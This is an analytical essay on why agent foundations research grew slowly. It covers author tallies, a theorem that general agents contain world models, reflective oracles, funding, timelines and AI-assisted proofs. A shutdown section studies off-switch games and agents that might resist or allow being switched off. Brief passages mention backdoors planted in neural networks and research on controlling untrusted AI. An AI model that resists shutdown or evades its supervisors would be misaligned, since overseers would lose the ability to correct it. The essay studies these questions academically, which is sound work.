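| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 24 | 8 |

An output counts under "MIRI" if any of its authors has worked at MIRI, held a MIRI fellowship or grant, or now works in the team that continues MIRI's research. It counts under "forum or programme" if no author meets those criteria but at least one posts research on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or joined the field through a programme such as PIBBSS.

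Several placements are debatable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is listed under MIRI only because one of its four authors, Jessica Taylor, helped develop reflective oracles there. Jeremy Gillen is listed under MIRI because he now works with three of its former researchers. Fernando Rosas's two papers are in the middle column because he entered the field through PIBBSS. The most doubtful entry in the last column is a paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, since Hutter has also written with Taylor.

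Outsiders therefore wrote 8 of the 45 outputs, or 18%. If they also wrote all four missing outputs, their share would be about a quarter.

Few of the eight papers concern MIRI's original problems. Three come from cryptography. Two of these are about backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a neural network, and the third is about the difference between detecting attacks on a machine-learning model and mitigating them. Arb Research filed all three under corrigibility, but they have little to do with an AI system that resists correction. Two others compare how different minds or networks represent the world. One of them, *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, uses "alignment" to mean how closely two systems' internal representations match, whatever their goals. In another paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. The last two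 are about whether a machine would let people switch it off.

However, the tally is biased against outsiders, because it includes blog posts as well as papers, and academics who never post on the forum can only be counted for papers. Only about twenty of the 45 outputs are papers, and outsiders wrote eight of those. The list also omits academics who don't describe their work as alignment, as well as two of the most relevant papers by company researchers.

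### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. It also proves that an observer can recover that model just by watching what the agent chooses.

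Richens and colleagues reached the question through an old dispute about whether intelligent machines need a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently without storing a description of it. Many later systems learned to act well without anyone giving them an explicit model. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether such systems could become fully general without learning one.

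Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*.

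For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)*q*, where *q* is the probability that the best possible strategy would succeed. The number δ is therefore the agent's maximum failure rate relative to that strategy.

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability *p* that pressing a certain lever opens a door. The observer tells the agent to press the lever ten times and make the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent must commit to one of these results with its first move, for instance by stepping left for the first and right for the second. The observer repeats this for different values of *r* and notes the value at which the agent switches sides.

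If *p* is 0.3, the door opens at most twice in ten tries with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore aims for "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and for "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. It switches at the median number of openings, which is three, so the observer can estimate that *p* is about 0.3.

An imperfect agent's switching point is less exact. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose either side when *r* is 2 or 3, because neither side is twice as likely as the other. But when *r* is 1 or 4, one side is more than five times as likely, and the agent has to choose it. The switch must come at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer's estimate is still within 0.1 of the truth.

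In general, Richens and colleagues proved,

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each press of the lever uses two steps of the goal and the opening move uses one, so a hundred presses make a goal of depth 201. If *p* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.015 at depth 2,001. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still reveals *p* to within 0.05 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth about 1,700.

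The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *p* is 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 201 could be wrong by 0.0033, which is more than three times *p*. A very capable agent could therefore know almost nothing about an unlikely disaster.

The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't recover any useful estimate of the probabilities from the agent's choices.

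They then tried a simplified version of the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, all the agents they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The goals in the proof are arguably little more than questions about *p*. Nobody can reliably choose correctly without knowing the answer, and few real tasks look like pressing a lever a hundred times and opening a door at most thirty times. I think this makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests, though the experiments suggest that the method doesn't depend on perfect coverage of such goals.

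The assumptions also remove most of what makes MIRI's problems difficult. The agent is outside its environment, as AIXI is, so it never has to model itself. It can always return to an earlier state, so it can't make an irreversible mistake. It sees its whole environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. It also doesn't address what an agent with its own goals would want.

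Richens and colleagues seem to have arrived independently at a question that was also on Alex Altair's research agenda. The four DeepMind researchers did know some of the community's work, though. One of them, Tom Everitt, had led a track at the first ILIAD conference, and they cite John Wentworth's discussion of the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. That theorem supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but by its standard a controller that did the same thing in every state could count as a model.

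Other researchers have already used the theorem for a different purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for AI agents, cites it as a reason to include world modelling in the development of more general agents. Research on the foundations of agency can spread quickly when it helps people build more capable systems, but this does not increase the number of people working on alignment.

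### Embedded agency in universities and companies

Much of the work on embedded agency outside MIRI comes from the academic field that studies AIXI. Hutter, who devised AIXI, works at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and co-wrote three of the four papers discussed here.

The most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it treat its own actions as more data to predict. People usually assumed that this would fail, which led MIRI's researchers to develop a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that the simpler approach fails.

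In Wyeth and Hutter's test world, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the world returns the same digit. They adapted an earlier theorem about prediction to show that, for some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on this rule, even though a person would spot it at once. This happens because the agent treats each of its actions as evidence about which program is producing the whole history, so some sequences of actions can mislead it about the world.

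Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one partly fixes the problem. They otherwise add up to less than one because some of the programs the agent considers stop producing output. With rescaling, the agent can learn any environment that follows fixed rules, but nobody knows whether this also works when the environment is partly random. The proof of failure also relies on someone choosing the worst possible actions. The agent might never choose those actions itself, so it may still behave well in reasonable environments.

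Cole Wyeth is at the University of Waterloo, but he also posts on LessWrong and received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wrote or co-wrote four of the nine agent foundations outputs in the tally. Much of the apparent academic uptake of agent foundations therefore comes from one person's choice of subject.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concerns a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Two players meet repeatedly and try to learn each other's strategies. They can be sure of learning them only if each gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the other will actually do. But what the second player does depends on its beliefs about the first, which depend on the first player's beliefs, and so on. Later game theorists mostly proved that various solutions were impossible.

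Reflective oracles break this loop because programs can query them about programs that use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues used them to construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Players with such beliefs who know the rules of their repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the rules can also get there if they occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and act as if it were true.

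Jan Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published an earlier solution at an academic conference in 2016, but they did not fully state or prove the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new version fully states and proves it, and also shows that an ordinary computer could approximate these strategies ever more closely, though the computer could never calculate how close its approximation was.

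*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is the clearest case of outsiders adopting one of MIRI's problems. Most of its 13 authors belong to Paradigms of Intelligence, a team at Google. They wanted to improve learning among several AI systems. Standard methods assume that an agent's environment stays the same while the agent learns, which is false if the environment contains other agents that are learning too. The researchers took the idea of an agent as part of its own world from Demski and Garrabrant, and made their agents predict their own actions along with everything else.

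An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI system must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other does. But if an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability *q*, its expected score is 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting, so it should cooperate if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

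This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, and philosophers have argued about it for decades. The Google team proved that, if their agents' hypotheses include the truth, the agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium in which each makes its best choice given such beliefs. They also showed why an agent might expect others to resemble it before it has met any. The agent gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world with two similar programs has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones.

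Kim and Lee (2026) needed a reflective oracle for another purpose in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Both work at KAIST, a university in South Korea, and have no apparent tie to MIRI. AIXI and all the other agents that theorists had proved optimal in the most general kinds of environment worked by modelling their environment. Several researchers had asked whether an agent could do without a model.

Kim and Lee's agent predicts how much reward will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks one at random. Future reward depends on the agent's later actions, which depend on its later predictions, so to learn, it needs hypotheses that include its own behaviour. A reflective oracle can supply them. Kim and Lee proved that the agent eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. This is consistent with the DeepMind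 theorem, which is about agents that can pursue many different goals, because Kim and Lee's agent pursues only one reward. An agent that stores no explicit model may also still reveal one through its choices.

Game theorists, a Google team and two researchers in South Korea have used reflective oracles. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators had written them up as theorems and linked them to game theory from the start, so outsiders could use them without reading LessWrong. That supports the claim about publication. But the papers that use them came about ten years after the first paper on reflective oracles, and Hutter or Taylor contributed to most of them, so the idea has not spread very far on its own.

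### Shutdown

Two papers in the tally, *Off-switching not guaranteed* by Sven Neth and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Andrew Garber and co-authors, are about switching machines off. Both build on the "off-switch game", a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2017. In the game, a robot has a plan but is unsure whether a person would like it. The robot can act at once, or wait and give the person a chance to switch it off.

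Suppose the plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 points to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the robot waits and the person stops only bad plans, the average is 6, so a robot that has the same goals as the person has a reason to leave the switch alone.

The reason to wait disappears if the person is a poor enough judge. If the person misjudges the plan four times in ten, whether it is good or bad, waiting is also worth only 2 points. Garber and co-authors' version, in which the players can't observe everything, matters because a powerful AI system might know far more than its supervisors, who would then be likely to make mistakes.

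It is unclear how Neth or Garber came to the subject. They used a model from a Berkeley laboratory rather than MIRI's formulation. But MIRI had put corrigibility on its agenda in 2014, so the Berkeley group may not have come to the problem entirely independently.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, where POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Such an agent would prefer a productive week to a wasted one, but would have no preference between running for one week and running for two. Under some further conditions, it would have no reason to spend effort delaying or hastening its shutdown. Thornley also posts on the forums, so he counts in the middle column of the tally. A strict search for people with no ties would miss an academic like him, who works on a narrow problem and takes part in the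 community's discussion of it.

### Decision theory and the missing work on self-trust

The tally contains little decision theory because Arb Research files much of it under research on systems of several AIs. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld work in that area on questions very close to MIRI's. They wrote *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* with Emery Cooper, about games whose players are computer programs that can simulate each other before they choose.

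Researchers at MIRI studied a similar game in 2014, in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The subject is older, though. The Google team's survey of earlier work includes papers from 1988 and 2004 on programs that can read each other's code, and philosophers were writing about cooperation between near-copies in the 1970s. Game theorists could therefore reach this problem through their own field, which already had journals and university posts. Their work, including that of Conitzer's group of eight, is good evidence that at least one of the original problems can support an academic career. It is weaker evidence that researchers took up the problem because of MIRI, since many of them might have studied the same games if MIRI had never existed.

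Self-trust has attracted no comparable outside interest. Demski wrote two of the four tiling outputs in the tally, and forum users wrote the other two. Some outsiders are aware of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter noted that nobody knows how the version of AIXI with reflective oracles would handle self-improvement, and called this an interesting research question.

The tools that outsiders have borrowed may partly explain why they have not taken up self-trust. Reflective oracles suit agents with unlimited computing power, which have little need for more capable successors. To study self-trust, outsiders would need a theory of limited reasoners that is as easy to use as the theory of unlimited ones. Logical induction is the closest MIRI has come to such a theory, but it did not settle the problem of self-trust, which Demski was still working on in 2024.

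## Could funding, language models or short timelines explain the slow growth?

Self-trust may have attracted few researchers for reasons unrelated to MIRI's culture or the difficulty of the problem. Funders may have offered too little money, experiments on language models may have been more appealing, or people may have expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could finish a theory. All three pressures changed after 2020, as new programmes were opening, so they could have offset the benefits of a more open culture.

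Language models and short timelines can't explain why the field was already small in 2020. By McAleese's count, it had 12 FTEs that year, seven years after MIRI made agent foundations its main research focus and two years before ChatGPT. At most, these two factors can explain why the field did not grow later.

### How much money was there?

The table lists the main grants whose size is public. The last two rows cover many kinds of alignment research, and the amount that goes to agent foundations doesn't seem to be public.

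| Source of money | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Orthogonal | by 2023 | at least $438,000 |
| Various | Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2023–24 | $123,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Dovetail | 2024 | $60,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Eisenstat, AFFINE and CORAL | 2025 | $977,000 |
| ARIA | Dovetail and Kosoy's agenda | 2025 for Dovetail | up to £500,000 each |
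| UK AI Security Institute | its Alignment Project | by 2026 | £30 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | 2026 | up to $160 million |

The first five rows add up to about $1.6 million, plus up to £1 million from ARIA. They leave out private gifts, MIRI's spending on its own team, and grants of unknown size, such as the support for Kosoy's agenda that Arb Research attributes to the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

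Groups that worked more with existing AI systems had far more money. Gavin lists $5.3 million in one year for Redwood Research, which tests ways of controlling AI systems that people can't trust, and $10.6 million for the Center for AI Safety. Those figures cover whole organisations, and the Center for AI Safety also spends money on work other than research, but Redwood alone had more in a year than the first five rows of the table combined. At the other extreme, one researcher had $33,200 to study forecasts that change what they predict, like the road map in Demski and Garrabrant's example.

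The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not neglect agent foundations, given the field's size. It recommended about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). The $977,000 for agent foundations in the table is about 3% of the AI money. Between 1.3% and 3% of technical safety researchers worked on agent foundations that year, depending on how many of MIRI's former team were still at work.

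More funding did not reliably lead to more staff, either. Timaeus had about ten FTEs by the end of 2023, when Gavin had found only $145,000 in funding for it. Orthogonal had at least three times as much funding but only an estimated three FTEs, which fell to about one by 2025.

A lack of money explains why hardly anyone could hire for the narrow problems between mid-2024 and summer 2026, but not why MIRI, which had ample reserves, chose not to expand its team in 2021 and 2022. It also doesn't explain why only 14 people applied for Dovetail's first paid fellowship, or why only 40 applied for a month at Iliad with $5,000 for expenses.

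### Did funders doubt the problems?

If funders gave little because they expected slow progress, the lack of money is a consequence of the problems and not a separate cause. Zvi (2025), who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, is unusually open about this reasoning in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Zvi expects the first human-level AI to be a language model, but thinks humanity's chances would be better with a design that people could steer mathematically. Zvi favours funding work on such designs because few people do it and real progress would be very valuable, even though the most likely outcome is too little progress to matter.

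Zvi worried that researchers might do "decision theory into the void", in papers that nobody reads or acts on, and that other projects had become more urgent. Neither worry implies that the problems are unsolvable. Zvi also recommended CORAL, but admitted not having had time to study its theory. Zvi relied partly on other people's judgement, as Ryan Kidd did with PIBBSS, and this favours applicants who know the right people.

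The Survival and Flourishing Fund's several tracks of evaluators disagreed about how much to give AFFINE for technical research. One track recommended $97,000, another $43,000 and a third nothing. The tracks have different aims, so the third track's recommendation may not reflect doubts about agent foundations.

Much more money became available once theorists could promise faster results. Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, to pursue what Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, called "under-resourced research bets". Its founders argued that AI could now speed up theoretical work. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Even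 1% of the grant would give agent foundations more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it in 2025.

ARIA has moved in the same direction. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* presents theory as part of a toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work. Both funders were willing to pay for mathematics, so the earlier funding shortage probably had a lot to do with how long they expected to wait for results. That largely fits the explanation that the problems themselves limited the field's growth.

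Part of the shortage was more accidental. MIRI had funded Kosoy's agenda as well as its own team, so when it changed course, several researchers had to find new funding at about the same time. A field with more than one major employer would have suffered less, regardless of the nature of its research problems.

Resolution's founders now think a shortage of experienced researchers to start new teams is one limit on how fast funders can spend. If so, money will matter less from now on, and recruitment will better reflect what people want to work on.

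### The pull of language models

There seems to be no public survey of safety researchers on whether language models drew them away from theory. MATS also does not appear to publish how many mentors and scholars it has in agent foundations. The remaining evidence is mostly about where researchers moved.

Gavin's 2023 review describes theory as what "used to be all we could do". Before there were capable AI systems to study, people worried about them had little else to work on. By 2023 a newcomer could choose interpretability, which Gavin considered an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents worked on improving the behaviour of existing models through further training in 2025, compared with 1 to 10 for most of the theoretical agendas.

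Some theorists of agency did move, at least partly, to work on language models. In 2023 Gavin listed Alex Turner under "shard theory", which treats an agent as a collection of influences that different situations activate. But the output that impressed Gavin that year was experimental. Two years later, Arb Research listed Turner among Google DeepMind's safety researchers and also named him for work on a training method for language models. Jan Kulveit's group at ACS split its attention between studying agents made of smaller agents and running experiments on how language models interact.

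Martín Soto, who had worked on updateless decision theory at PIBBSS, appears in the 2025 review under "asymptotic guarantees", which is research on proving that a safety method would work given enough data and training. Soto therefore seems to have moved towards present-day AI without giving up theory. Kaarel Hänni, whom Gavin listed in 2023 for work on the internal activity of neural networks, went the other way and joined Resolution's agent foundations team in 2026.

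These few cases show that the pull exists, but not how strong it is. Many of the people who study language models would never have worked on self-trust. Language models also brought Daniel Murfet, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai into AI safety, so the models added researchers to the field as well as diverting some.

The pull of language models also overlaps with the explanation that the problems themselves limited growth. Experiments on language models attract people partly because they give quick feedback, which agent foundations lacks. Higher salaries and the excitement around language models are separate attractions that could draw people away from any kind of theory. Resolution's founders think that researchers who join an AI company to try something different find it hard to resist its urgent experimental work, and they worry that the same could happen in their own organisation.

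Language models therefore help explain why the neighbouring topics attracted more newcomers and why PIBBSS projects became more experimental. They don't explain why decision theory became established in universities and self-trust did not, since neither topic depends on experiments with neural networks.

### Would a theory arrive in time?

The argument from short timelines can be put as a calculation. Suppose a line of research needs *t* years, and powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, with a median wait of *m* years. The chance that the research finishes first is

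2^(−*t*/*m*)

The median timeline in MIRI's 2023 staff poll was nine years. With that median, research that takes thirty years has about a 10% chance of finishing in time, and research that takes three years has a 79% chance. If the median is three years, the chances fall to about 0.1% and 50%.

Short timelines deter people from slow problems much more than from quick ones. If the problem of self-trust could be solved in three years, it would still be worth attempting. People who leave because time is short are also judging how hard the problem is, so short timelines are not fully separate from the problem's difficulty as an explanation.

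People who understood the tiling problem abandoned it partly because they expected no practical results for decades, which fits the argument about short timelines. That argument does not explain why the field was small when most researchers expected to have much more time.

Gillen, who leads the announcement of Resolution's new team, accepts most of the argument but still sees value in continuing to work gradually on the problems. Gillen also wants curiosity to motivate the team, because researchers who think only about AI risk can easily drift away from the deepest confusions. A researcher motivated by curiosity has less need to believe that a theory will arrive in time.

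The other reply is that AI systems may soon do much of the research. Resolution's founders argue that theory suits automation better than most alignment research, because a proof is a strong check on whether apparent progress is real. But they are not confident that automation will work in time. Today's models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove, and mistakes here can be very hard to catch.

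### What have AI-written proofs contributed?

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years (Scientific American, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, some set of loops covers every link exactly twice. A more advanced OpenAI model then solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

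The clearest use of language models in agent foundations is the proof that approximate stochastic natural latents imply approximate deterministic ones, announced in *Redux* (Lorell, 2026). Lorell proved this in about a month with language models, after four months of human work had failed to produce a proof.

Volunteers using AI have since reduced the constant in the theorem from 1,771 to below 7. If a stochastic latent has an error of 0.001 bits, there must now be a deterministic one with an error of less than 0.007 bits. Another computer calculation showed that the constant must be above 2, so it can't be reduced much further.

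Results still depended on who was directing the models. One reader had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Fable to prove the same thing. Fable produced a purported proof, but it kept finding and repairing flaws during another week of translating the argument into Lean, and the reader gave up.

Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what people meant. One volunteer used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, and later noticed that the proof, though correct, used the wrong kind of redundancy. With three observations, it covered latents that any two observations determine together, but the volunteer had wanted latents that each observation determines alone. The volunteer then extended the proof to cover both kinds.

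A language model also helped to work out which statement was worth proving. The theorem bounds the sum of a latent's errors. One volunteer wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error could be no larger than the stochastic latent's, but Claude Opus 5 showed that this was false.

Its counterexample uses two coins that match 90% of the time, and so share 0.531 bits of information. A stochastic latent that reveals the first coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent can't be slightly informative in this way. If it is always blank, its mediation error is 0.531 bits, just over the limit. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times the stochastic one's. Claude also suggested a different strengthening that avoids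 the difficulty.

Even so, the proof had not yet brought much understanding. A reader asked Lorell why such a simple-looking statement had no simple proof, and whether some theory was missing or the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell didn't know and had not studied the proof closely, but hoped that a simpler one would be more revealing.

AI-assisted mathematics is also appearing in work closer to self-trust. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), from an extension of the MATS programme, studies players who get stuck in bad equilibria with their own future selves. Its author had substantial help from AI in developing the mathematics, which defines new kinds of equilibrium as well as analysing existing ones.

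### Hard proofs or missing definitions?

If the problems themselves slowed agent foundations, the reason may be that its theorems were hard to prove or that nobody knew which definitions to use. These explanations used to look alike from outside, because in either case people would work for years without publishing much. Language models that are good at proofs could let observers tell them apart, because they remove far more of the first obstacle than of the second.

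Suppose a research programme would take people thirty years, and AI makes proving theorems ten times faster but speeds up nothing else. If proofs are 80% of the work, the programme now takes 8.4 years. If they are 20%, it takes 24.6 years. With a median of nine years until powerful AI, the chance of finishing before then rises from 10% to 52% in the first case, but only to 15% in the second. With a median of three years, the chances are 14% and 0.3%. AI good enough to provide this speed-up is also a reason to expect a shorter median, so the chance may be lower than 52% even in the first case.

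Some evidence suggests that definitions are the larger part of the work. Dovetail told applicants in 2025 that almost all its ideas were "pre-mathematical", and that the first task was to translate them into a suitable formalism. It suggested six projects. One was the conjecture about natural latents, which was already stated exactly and which language models have now helped to prove. Another was to extend a known theorem about information and control to several steps in time. The other four were to explain an existing theorem, review how two ways of describing goals differ, find more realistic assumptions for the DeepMind theorem on world models, and formalise the idea that human values are fragile. A theorem prover alone would be little help with most of these.

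A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, even thought it was not feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter. If that is right, mathematicians and AI systems can't simply take over the work.

Definitions can matter more than theorems in ordinary mathematics too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis judged that the real innovation in one of his preprints was the language that made its theorem possible, especially two definitions that later appeared in a 700-page book. Proving the theorem showed that these definitions were good. A proof found by brute effort, without a new concept, would have been worth less to later researchers.

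Making proofs easier may still help people find definitions. A theorist who tries a new definition of trust has to work out what follows from it, and may spend months before finding that it allows something absurd. If a language model can find the absurd consequence in a day, the theorist can try many more definitions. Faster progress would therefore not prove that hard proofs had been the only obstacle.

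Resolution's agent foundations team could provide a better comparison, because the same people will use the same tools on different topics. Its work on concepts starts from condensation, which already has exact definitions and a main theorem, while its work on trust has no theory as complete to start from. If AI speeds up the work on concepts much more than the work on trust, missing definitions are probably what has held back research on self-trust.
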